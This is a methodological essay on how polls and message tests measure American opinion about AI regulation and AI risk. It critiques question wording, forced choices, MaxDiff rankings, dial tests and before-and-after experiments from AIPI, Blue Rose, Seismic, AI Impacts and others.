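A gap of 12 points therefore means agreement is about 6 points too high. AIPI found that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which would correct to about 80%. This assumes that acquiescence is equally strong in both directions, and that people answer questions about AI policy much as they answer questions about election news they only partly remember. The true correction could be larger or smaller, but it would have to be at least 36 points to remove the majority.

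Acquiescence also explains only part of the difference between AIPI's formats. Its three agree-disagree questions drew 82% to 86%, with an average of 84%. Eight other questions on federal oversight (five choices between two approaches and three support-or-oppose questions) drew 59% to 78%, with an average of 67%. Acquiescence of 6 points would account for about a third of that 17-point gap.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the content of the questions. Six of the eight oversight questions included an argument for the other side, and all eight concerned a rule or procedure. The agree-disagree questions included no opposing argument, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch if nobody mentions a drawback. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism and that academics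 have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem. The 86% who agreed were endorsing a goal, and they might disagree about any particular law meant to achieve it.

Another of the statements combined two claims, that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, but respondents could give only one answer. Someone who considers the risk remote but sees no harm in Congress looking into it would probably agree. We therefore can't take the 84% who agreed as the share of voters who think the risk is serious.

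### Choosing between two options

A forced choice asks people which of two positions they prefer. It largely avoids acquiescence because there is no statement to agree with, which is why Cruz and colleagues recommend showing people both versions of a belief. But a forced choice measures support for an option relative to the alternative, so the result depends heavily on which alternative the survey offers.

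AIPI's questions on local data centres show how this works:

| Options | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no new data centres, or allow them with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Allow them with guardrails on AI, or allow them with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Allow no new data centres, or allow them with guardrails on AI | 38% | 47% | 15% |

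Support for the same ban fell from 57% to 38%, but voters need not have been confused. A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and unregulated data centres least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the third. All three results are consistent with that ranking being common. Neither figure is the single level of support for a ban, and a sponsor who asked only one of the questions could have made the ban look popular or unpopular, depending on which one it chose.

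The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) deserves credit for publishing all three, but its web summary is less careful. It describes the 57% as support for banning a data centre "built under no AI-specific rules", when respondents had chosen to allow no new data centres in their community. The guardrails were also a bundle that could include safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, so we can't tell which part persuaded people. None of the options dealt with electricity bills, water or noise, and a resident who objected to data centres on those grounds would have had little reason to care about rules for AI models.

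An option looks more popular when the alternative is extreme. AIPI's best result for oversight, 78% to 8%, came from a question that pitted mandatory guardrails against no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for anything illegal. When the alternative was voluntary review, company-led standards or light-touch oversight, 20% to 24% chose it. Opponents of strict rules usually propose something closer to these milder alternatives, so these results better measure opinion on the actual policy dispute.

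Pollsters can also build a premise into an option. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development. That phrase combines speed with regulation, so someone who wants strict rules and fast progress has no obvious answer. Only 5% wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible", and the institute calls them the only supporters of the status quo. But people can be satisfied with the present pace without wanting the fastest possible one.

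In the same survey, 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Since 73% backed slow development, at least 37% must have backed both (73 + 64 − 100), assuming everyone answered both questions. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later. Or they may have approved of anything that sounded cautious, in which case neither figure shows support for a specific policy.

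### Whether AIPI's questions were balanced

The AI Policy Institute says in its methodology that it used "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items", and that it paired each option in its forced choices with the strongest objection to it. Some of the questions fit this description. For example, before choosing between company-led and government-led standards, respondents read that companies understand the technology best and that the risks could affect the public and national security. They preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%.

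The description does not fit the three choices at the start of the report: guardrails, a ban and no regulation. Respondents read that guardrails would address extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI "evading human control", but read nothing about the possible drawbacks of guardrails. AIPI knew the opposing case, since its report says that sceptics credit AI with speeding up drug discovery and widening access to legal and medical expertise, and fear that early rules would help China. It could have included any of these points in the no-regulation option.

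What AIPI published also makes it hard to call the ordering neutral. In all five choices about federal oversight, the option with the stronger government role appears second. In the support-or-oppose questions, the critics' view comes last. AIPI may have shuffled the answers for each respondent, but it doesn't mention this in its toplines. By contrast, the Pew Research Center (2026) notes in its toplines that it rotated the first two answers to a question on whether AI will create or destroy jobs.

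AIPI also says it used split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different versions of a question, but the toplines show no sign of them. The toplines list fewer respondents for only two questions, about people's 2024 vote and which party they leaned towards, and both depended on earlier answers. If everyone answered all eight oversight questions in a row, some may have stuck with their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the agreement between the questions weaker evidence than it looks.

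AIPI also asked some stronger questions, which paired a single proposal with a critics' argument. Support was 59% for national-security testing, 65% for formal review before release and 71% for mandatory safety tests. These are probably the survey's best figures for judging whether voters favour oversight. They suggest that a solid majority does, though a smaller one than the 86% AIPI put at the top of its report.

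### Middle answers

In June 2026, AIPI and the Pew Research Center both asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI. AIPI found 18% excited, 56% concerned and 19% "totally neutral". Pew found 9% excited, 52% concerned and 37% "equally concerned and excited". Someone who relies on AI at work and fears what it will do to their children could easily choose Pew's middle answer, but AIPI's would not describe them. On AIPI's scale, some of these people may have chosen "somewhat excited" instead.

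The two questions also differed in other ways, as Pew asked about AI in daily life and AIPI asked about its growth and risks. Concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about three to one in AIPI's version and by almost six to one in Pew's. If the format caused this gap, it made the public look less alarmed in AIPI's poll, even though AIPI wants to show public alarm.

A middle answer can also be counted with either side. Half of AIPI's respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would not let them regulate at all. AIPI adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state laws could add the first and third and report, just as accurately, that 66% don't want states to regulate once Congress has acted.

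Older polls show even larger differences. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave people more answer options, including milder ones. In its poll, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% equal amounts. People with a slight preference may have chosen "equal" in the first poll because Monmouth offered no milder option. However, Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have frightened people.

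The format may not explain the whole change, because the two polls also disagreed on a very similar question. Both asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55% supported this in Monmouth's poll, compared with 70% in Rethink Priorities'. Something else caused that 15-point gap, perhaps the sample or the news between the two polls.

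Answers also depend on whether a question sets a time limit or asks people to choose from a list. When YouGov asked in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, 44% answered "very" or "somewhat" likely. Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. When it asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. A sponsor could honestly describe the public as worried about extinction or as barely thinking about it, depending on which of these questions it asked.

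### Two questions about optimism

Blue Rose Research asked two questions about optimism toward AI that differed by a few words. When it asked about "the long-term impact" of AI on society as a whole, 18% of respondents were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about "the future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

Pessimism barely changed between the two questions, while optimism more than doubled. One explanation is that the questions differ in meaning, since a person can be optimistic that AI will keep improving and still doubt that society will benefit. People also seem gloomier about society than about themselves. *Study Report*, Travis M.'s October 2025 survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society but only 35% about its effects on their own lives.

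The answer options may also have affected the results. On the question about society, 29% chose "not sure", and Blue Rose Research reports no such figure for the other question. If people without firm views tend to give optimistic answers when pushed to choose, offering "not sure" would lower optimism more than pessimism. To separate the explanations, Blue Rose would have had to vary the wording and the options independently.

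### Workers against technology companies

In the question that drew the most criticism, from March 2026, respondents chose which of two priorities was more important for the government in managing AI. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and benefits such as health care, even if this limits technology companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives to innovate so that America outcompetes the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents preferred the first option by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. Gizmodo cited the question as evidence that the pitch for trickle-down economics had largely failed.

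ITIF considers this a false dichotomy because it thinks workers can gain without technology companies losing. It argues that higher productivity makes life affordable, even though it eliminates some jobs.

Each option has a downside, but the downsides are very unequal. Helping workers hurts only technology companies, whereas helping the companies means Americans lose their jobs. Respondents could not choose to encourage innovation and use the proceeds to support displaced workers, a combination many economists and politicians would favour. A harder test would have warned that limiting profits might slow medical research or let China take the lead.

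A later question is worse because it offered only two answers besides "not sure". Blue Rose Research asked how people would prefer to fund a programme for workers displaced by AI, and they could choose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI (49%) or a tax on people with more than $50 million (27%). According to the slide's title, voters want those who benefit from AI to pay, but respondents could not say that anyone else should pay or that there should be no programme.

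AIPI used a similar trade-off in June. It asked whether AI policy should prioritize keeping powerful AI from America's enemies or giving developers the freedom to innovate, and voters chose the first by 71% to 17%. Many presumably want both, and few would put anything ahead of stopping their enemies.

Blue Rose does not appear to have replied to ITIF in public, but a defender could argue that governments do have to set priorities, and that Blue Rose asked which aim was more important, not which one to abandon. The worker option also led among Trump voters, by 50% to 24%, so the result was not just Democrats recognising their own party's language. When Blue Rose asked in the same survey how to protect people from AI job losses, it did include an option for the government not to intervene. Only 15% chose it, while 54% wanted the government to ensure that new jobs were available.

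These answers make it likely that most Americans want some help for workers, but the 58% still isn't a good measure of how voters would weigh that help against economic growth. ITIF's position is closer to the winning option than its tone suggests, since it complains that governments do a poor job of helping displaced workers find new jobs.

ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with loaded language before measuring their views. Priming means that an earlier question or statement affects how people answer a later one. ITIF cites the claim that the economy is "already rigged for the elite", but that language comes from Blue Rose's commentary. Blue Rose did ask whether things in America are rigged for the elite, and 64% said yes. According to the slides, however, it asked that in December 2025 and asked about workers and technology companies in a different survey three months later.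 The first question could have primed answers to the second only if Blue Rose also asked it in March.

Question order may also have primed respondents. Blue Rose's March survey asked how concerned people were about AI eliminating industries, lowering wages and taking jobs from young people. If these questions came first, respondents had just been thinking about unemployment when they had to choose between workers and technology companies. The slides don't give the order, so nobody outside the firm can check.

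One pair of results in that list suggests that merely mentioning AI raised concern. Fifty-two per cent of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that this would happen *because of AI*. Anyone worried about losing a job to AI should also be worried about losing a job, so the second figure should not be higher. With 6,594 respondents, the difference is unlikely to be chance, so at least some people must have been reacting to the wording.

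ITIF has a stronger case when it says that Blue Rose mixes general economic anxiety with worries about AI. The question about a rigged system doesn't mention AI. Blue Rose still concludes that voters see the cost of living and AI as "one unified threat", though its slides include no question about whether they do.

### Letting respondents hear both cases

One alternative is to show people arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. University of Maryland researchers surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025 for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. One proposal would require the government or an independent tester to check AI programs before anyone used them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, and then said whether they favoured it.

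Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing one convincing. So in each pair, at least 41% found both arguments convincing. The most successful opposing argument was that federal bureaucrats would gain excessive power over AI programs and could insert their own biases. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

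This is better evidence of considered support than agreement with a single statement. The researchers took some of the opposing arguments from real opponents, including papers by the Center for Data Innovation, and the opposing argument came last in each pair. The background text was less balanced. It compared testing AI in advance to testing new drugs, and described the alternative as acting only after a product had harmed consumers.

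The Program for Public Consultation also asked people to rate the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Seventy per cent rated it above 5, compared with the 79% who favoured it. So at least 9% of the sample favoured the proposal but considered it no better than tolerable, which the 79% figure alone wouldn't have shown. The survey had no control group or earlier answers to compare, so it can't show whether the debate changed anyone's mind.

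Earlier questions in a long questionnaire can also affect later answers. AIPI asked voters whether they were excited or concerned about AI only after thirteen questions that mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among other things. In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. asked participants about their overall concern both before and after showing them 16 specific worries in random order. The list could not influence the first answer, and comparing it with the second shows whether answers shifted. All participants read a one-sentence definition of each worry, and a random half also read a longer description with examples.

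Travis M.'s summary of the findings, *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports that giving people more information about the risks did not increase their concern. This is some evidence against the idea that any long list of dangers will frighten respondents, but with about 200 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Because both groups read about all 16 worries, comparing the short and long descriptions also can't show how the list itself affected concern.

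The study's scale for rating the worries was also slanted, because participants could report no concern about a development but could not say they welcomed it. The scale ran from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned", with "somewhat concerned" as the midpoint. Travis M. reports that 75% of participants averaged above that midpoint, and concludes that the public is concerned overall.

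## Asking people which messages persuade them

Sponsors want to know which message will change minds or get people to act, and the cheapest way to find out is to show people the messages and ask them. Respondents can rate each message, pick the best from a list, turn a dial while they listen, or report how much a message persuaded them. Sponsors then use these judgements to predict the treatment effect, which they often predict poorly.

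### Why a convincing message may change nothing

People tend to find an argument convincing when they already accept its conclusion. A parent who worries about chatbots will probably rate a message about children and chatbots highly, but the message may not make them much more worried. A less familiar argument might irritate the same parent and get a low rating, yet still increase their worry.

A 2018 review by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe covered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived persuasiveness and actual effects on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The message rated more persuasive also had the larger effect in 58% of pairs, a rate not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

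Defenders of ratings can point to Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, who combined 40 results. They found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, and concluded that ratings are useful for designing campaigns. O'Keefe replies that this correlation is about people, not messages. It shows that a person who rates a message highly tends to end up closer to its position. A campaign needs to know whether a message with higher ratings has a larger effect, and the answer can be the opposite, as these invented figures show:

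| Reader | Message | Rating of the message (0–10) | Concern about AI afterwards (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried | Jobs | 9 | 8 |
| Not worried | Jobs | 4 | 3 |
| Already worried | Extinction | 8 | 9 |
| Not worried | Extinction | 3 | 4 |

Across the four readers, the correlation between rating and concern is 0.92. Yet the jobs message has the higher average rating (6.5 against 5.5), while the extinction message leaves its readers more concerned (also 6.5 against 5.5). If the two pairs of readers started out alike, a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the wrong message. The correlation is high only because worried people rate warnings higher. O'Keefe cites studies in which smokers who already planned to quit rated anti-smoking advertisements higher than other smokers did. That pattern would appear even if the advertisements had no effect.

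The 58% may be slightly too pessimistic for AI messages. No pretest can reliably rank two messages that have nearly the same effect, and a message about jobs probably differs from one about extinction by more than two versions of a health leaflet do. But good ratings don't guarantee that a message will work better in practice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people in two pretests rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports randomised tests of four messages. All four made people more willing to follow health guidance than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message across three studies.

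Professionals are not clearly better than the public at predicting which messages persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with the measured effects of 172 written political messages. Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance, and practitioners did no better than laypeople, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects. The result from Broockman and colleagues deserves more weight because it rests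 on 172 messages, rather than seven on one subject.

### Asking people how far they moved

Some sponsors ask respondents directly about the change, as Toscano and Stone did with candidates' stances on AI. Pollsters often use such questions. Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 of them in American polls from 2017 and 2018 (*Asking About Attitude Change*, 2021).

One example comes from the 2017 Senate race in Alabama, where women had accused the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, of sexual misconduct when they were underage. A poll asked voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Few of them can have meant that the allegations had won them over. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway, and use the term "response substitution" for answering a question about change by reporting where one stands. In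 the notation used earlier for treatment effects, the pollster asks whether Y(message) is higher or lower than Y(no message), and the respondent answers with Y(message).

To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock let a random part of their sample state their level of support before the question about change. These people were about 10 points less likely than the rest to report any change.

They also compared reported changes with the results of randomised experiments. One experiment concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, learning of the accusation hardly changed Democrats' support, since most had none to withdraw, but it lowered Republicans' support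 by about two points on a seven-point scale.

Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the direct question gave the wrong direction of effect in 12 of 20 comparisons. Random guessing would get about 10 wrong. A few of the 12 may not be real errors, because some of the true effects were close to zero, where the direction of the experimental estimate is partly luck. Even so, this is a poor record for a question that pollsters use so often.

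Graham and Coppock propose asking people for their present view and then for the view they would have held without the information. This counterfactual format got the direction wrong in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. The comparison somewhat overstates the format's accuracy, because the counterfactual estimates reuse answers from the benchmark experiment, so chance errors push both in the same direction. People also still misjudge how information affects their views. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects the article's claim that the three errors were all too small to distinguish from zero. In one of them, Democrats believed the accusation had hurt Cornish by about half a point, but the experiment found no loss.

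A SurveyMonkey test shows how much the format can affect answers to questions about concern. After a new COVID variant emerged, 39% of people said they were more concerned when asked directly about the change, compared with 17% in the counterfactual format. The share who were less concerned was 16% with the direct question and 8% with the counterfactual format. SurveyMonkey had no experiment to check either format against, but a sponsor could have published either 39% or 17% as the rise in public concern.

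### Wilson's three-minute test

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, used the direct question in his pilot. He asked the 100 readers of his four texts whether what they had read had affected their concern about catastrophic risks such as loss of control or human extinction. These were the answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Less concerned | 2% |
| No change | 19% |
| Slightly more concerned | 27% |
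| Moderately more concerned | 31% |
| Much more concerned | 21% |

The last three rows add up to the 79% that Wilson reports. The average session lasted three minutes and one second, including the time people spent answering and entering their payment details. Wilson concludes that public concern about AI risk is "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence.

The answer options alone make that conclusion doubtful. Three of the five describe more concern and only one describes less, so someone clicking at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Response substitution is also a problem, because a person who was already worried could tick "much more concerned" just to express that worry. Everyone read a warning about AI, so there was no comparison group to show how many people would have claimed to be more concerned after reading about something else.

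Twenty of the 100 people were Wilson's friends and family, some of whom had listened to him talk about AI risk for months. They can't account for the result, because even if all 20 said they were more concerned, so did 59 of the 80 strangers (74%).

Wilson also misreads one of his statistics. He reports a Cohen's f of 0.228 for concern, and takes it to mean that the texts had a moderate impact. But Cohen's f measures how far the average results for the four texts differ from one another, relative to the spread of answers within each group. If all four texts had terrified everyone equally, f would be close to zero. It can be worked out from the F statistic in his analysis:

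f = √(F × 3/96) = √(1.67 × 3/96) = 0.228

The 3 and the 96 come from the four groups and 100 people. If the texts all had the same effect, F would still average about 1, which corresponds to an f of about 0.18. Wilson's f for support for regulation is 0.176, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

The pilot assigned texts to readers at random, so the changes in concern they reported can be compared between texts. Wilson scored answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned". A story about people gradually losing control of AI averaged 1.88, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally averaged 1.24. He says the differences between texts were not statistically significant and treats them as leads for a larger study. Readers also spent longer on the story (4 minutes 11 seconds, against 3 minutes 5 seconds), so its length may have raised its score.

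For the same money, Wilson could have given half his participants an irrelevant text and asked everyone how concerned they were. This would have estimated the right quantity, the effect on the share of people who were concerned, but very imprecisely. With 50 people in each half, the margin of error would have been about 20 points either way.

### How the Seismic Foundation ranked 18 messages

The Seismic Foundation asked people to choose between messages instead of describing their reactions. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans through five online panels. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. The foundation wanted to learn which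 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Trippenbach and colleagues give several reasons for using MaxDiff. Ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale, as they did in the University of Maryland survey, where majorities called both sides' arguments convincing. Some people also rate generously and others harshly, but this doesn't matter when everyone has to name one best and one worst message. Choosing from four messages is also easier than ranking 18. These are good reasons to prefer MaxDiff to ratings, but the claim that it resembles real decisions is weaker, because someone scrolling through a phone sees one appeal at a time and decides whether to respond to it at all.

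The simplest MaxDiff score is a count:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1 to 1. In this design each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats (15 × 4), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,200 − 600)/3,540, or 0.17.

Analysts often fit a statistical model instead. It gives each message *i* a strength *u*, and the probability that people pick it as the best of the four is:

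P(*i* is best) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*u*) for the four messages shown

Neither calculation has a zero point that means "no effect". Each question produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. In the model, adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the probabilities. The scores would therefore look the same whether all 18 messages persuaded people to call their representatives or none did. A score of zero means a message is average for this list, and a negative score means it is below average, not that it puts people off.

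This limitation matters because many messages have no measurable effect. The consultancy Teneo tested arguments in favour of AI in the UK, and only one shifted opinion, raising support from 45% to 56%. MaxDiff would have ranked the other arguments too, placing one with no detectable effect second.

Researchers can add a rough threshold by asking, after each set, whether any of the four messages would make the respondent act. That still relies on people's forecasts of their own behaviour. A control group would solve this problem but require a much larger sample. Dividing 1,063 people between 18 messages and a control group would leave about 56 in each, far too few to detect an effect of typical size. MaxDiff gives a much more precise answer from the same sample because the question is easier to answer.

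Nobody in Seismic's test signed a petition or contacted anyone. Researchers often don't need to observe behaviour if they measure effects properly. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe drew on 317 studies and found that messages' relative effects on attitudes and intentions were very similar to their relative effects on behaviour. Seismic could have randomly assigned people to one of a few messages and asked each group how likely they were to contact a representative. Asking people to pick the most compelling message from a set is not an equivalent measure.

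The foundation's own focus groups give reason to doubt that a high-scoring message leads to political action. Jobs ranked first, but participants rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Seismic could reply that it wants to mobilise people, not convert them, so it makes sense to start with what already worries them. That strategy is reasonable, but its success depends on how many people act, which the test did not measure.

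### Judging a theme by three messages

Existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes, and Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". They overstate even the ranking when they write, in their abstract and in a summary published through the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, that existential risk performed worst across all demographics. In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

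A bigger problem is that only three messages represented each theme, so one message could greatly change a theme's average. In the mental health theme, respondents disliked a message whose narrator found AI a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average rises from negative to zero, the same as the average for the whole list. Someone who read only the theme averages might have concluded that Americans don't care about AI and mental health.

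Surveying more people would not have helped, because it would have measured the same three messages per theme more precisely, and only more messages could show how a theme does in general. Suppose, for illustration, that scores for messages on the same theme typically vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. With three messages per theme, the standard error of a theme's average is 0.15/√3, or about 0.09, and that of the difference between two themes is about 0.12. A 95% interval for that difference would extend about 0.34 either way, which is very wide on a scale from −1 to 1.

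The format may also have put existential risk at a disadvantage. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length, which makes the comparison of wording fair but leaves little room to explain how AI could escape human control, an idea that needs more explanation for most people than losing a job. The AI Impacts experiment used eleven arguments for extinction risk, and three short messages can't cover that range. If practitioners are as poor at predicting which messages persuade people as Broockman and colleagues found, nobody can be confident that these three were good examples.

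Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few of the possible messages, and that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations, such as people's wish to avoid thoughts of death. Their results still support the narrower claim that, in October 2025, Americans on these panels generally found the tested messages about jobs and children more compelling than those about existential risk. The messages about children had the most consistent scores, so that theme's good result probably depends least on the wording. A campaign could reasonably start with either theme, but the ranking is no reason to abandon existential risk before someone has tested better messages against a control group.

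### Dial tests before and after an incident

Engagious held its first round of dial tests on 28 and 29 July 2026 and its second on 13 and 20 August. Each round included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script relied on warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

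Between the rounds, the full extent of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident became known, and the August script used the story of the escaped OpenAI model instead. Engagious reports that participants no longer saw warnings about future dangers as fearmongering, and concludes that a message needs a real example of harm to make catastrophic risk plausible.

That may well be right, but by August the script, the participants and the news had all changed. Engagious says most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, so news coverage of it probably wasn't the main cause. The August groups may still have included more open-minded conservatives. If each group had ten members, the study compared 20 conservatives in July with 20 in August, and a difference in the share persuaded would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Engagious doesn't report the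 number of participants or the dial scores, so readers can't judge how large its "sizable persuasive effect" was.

Playing the July script to a random half of the August participants would have isolated the script's effect. It would not have shown how long the story would continue to provoke strong reactions. Many participants were horrified because the incident was news to them, and people who already know about it may react less strongly.

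Engagious also played a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This shows only that one script failed, though the firm takes it as a sign that the other side's arguments are weak. Teneo's result suggests that an argument for AI can work, at least in Britain.

The sessions were more useful for showing how people reason. In July, participants supported six proposed policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those policies might not need to convince people first that AI could cause extinction. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.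 Liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules and that the government could enforce them.

A sponsor can use findings like these to rewrite a script or to decide what to test in an experiment. Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges* describes a similar purpose, with staff watching reactions moment by moment, looking for the reasons behind them and adjusting the wording. On another page, the firm makes a much stronger claim, telling clients they can proceed "knowing that your message will work". A dial records second by second whether people like what they are hearing, which is again a measure of perceived persuasiveness.

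Moderators can also suggest answers to participants. In August, people brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films after the new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* tries to avoid this by having a large sample of people speak at length about AI in their own words. This could show how many people raise jobs or children without a cue, which a handful of focus groups cannot show.

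## Before-and-after tests, control groups and demand effects

Before-and-after tests avoid the main weakness of self-reported change, because researchers calculate the change by subtracting each person's first answer from their second. But the average change also includes the effects of everything else that happened between the two questions and of having answered the first one.

### What else moves the second answer

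Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, reads an argument and then answers 30%. The argument may have worried her. She may instead have guessed that the researcher wanted a higher number and given one, which is called a demand effect. She may have read the question carefully only the second time, and noticed that it covered a loss of human control as well as extinction. Or she may have had no definite number in mind, and used both 20% and 30% to mean "not very likely".

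The wish to seem consistent can instead hide some of a message's effect. A person who remembers answering 20% may repeat it even if the argument affected their view.

Random slips cancel out across many people if they are as likely to raise answers as lower them, but this isn't true near the end of a scale. If someone answers 0% by accident the first time, any change in their second answer must be upward. Drop-out can also distort the results, because researchers can calculate a change only for people who answer twice. If those who find the argument silly quit halfway, the people who remain will look easier to persuade than the group that started.

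A control group deals with part of this. Its members answer the same question twice and read something irrelevant in between, so that:

treatment effect = average change in the message group − average change in the control group

Rereading the questions and making random mistakes should affect both groups alike, so subtracting the control group's change from the message group's change removes these effects. It removes the effect of wanting to please the researcher only if the control group's irrelevant text gives people the same hint about what the researcher wants. It doesn't remove the effect of people's wish to give consistent answers, because that wish suppresses changes the message would have caused, and the control group has few such changes to suppress.

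### How AI Impacts tested eleven arguments

AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people in four rounds in 2024, including 500 in the main round. In that round, 20% raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, excluding responses to the dummy argument about music. Estimates were fairly high overall, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

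This is weak evidence that the arguments worked at all. Twenty per cent of 500 is 100 people and 15% is 75. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to move up or down, chance would still produce a gap of at least 25 people about 7% of the time.

The evidence for a ranking of the arguments is much weaker. Of the 45 or so people who read each argument, about nine would raise their estimates. The standard error of that 20% share is √(0.2 × 0.8/45), or 6 percentage points. If all eleven arguments were equally good, we would still expect the highest-scoring one to move about 29% of its readers upward and the lowest-scoring one about 11%, so chance alone could make one argument look nearly three times as good as another. Reliably telling an argument that moves 25% of readers from one that moves 15% takes about 250 readers for each, or 2,750 people for all eleven.

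AI Impacts noticed that arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates most, followed by those about dangerous new agents. A group of three arguments has about 135 readers, so its result is steadier than that of any single argument. But AI Impacts seems to have grouped the arguments after seeing the results, and almost any list of eleven arguments will contain some pattern that looks meaningful. The groups are a reasonable starting point for a larger test.

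The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, although campaigners use it constantly. A commenter on AI Impacts' post suggested an explanation. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, and more than half of the respondents had started above that. Someone who began at 30% and took the experts seriously should have lowered their estimate. If this explanation is right, the argument did persuade people, but it persuaded them that extinction was less likely than they had thought.

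### A placebo about music

The argument about music served as a placebo, an inert message presented in the same way as the real ones. AI Impacts introduced it with the same sentence as the others, "Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity". It therefore gave readers the same hint about what the researchers were looking for, but no reason to expect a catastrophe. Comparing the real arguments with the music argument should remove much of the demand effect along with the noise.

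All eleven arguments received average ratings between 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how compelling they were. People who rated the placebo highly may have meant that it was a compelling argument about music. Those ratings would be sensible, but they would not help in judging a warning about extinction.

Only about 45 people read the placebo. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the placebo group and everyone else would have a standard error of 10 × √(1/455 + 1/45), or about 1.6 points, which is more than the average rise of 1.3. AI Impacts therefore couldn't have shown that its real arguments worked better than the placebo, a remark about music, even if they did.

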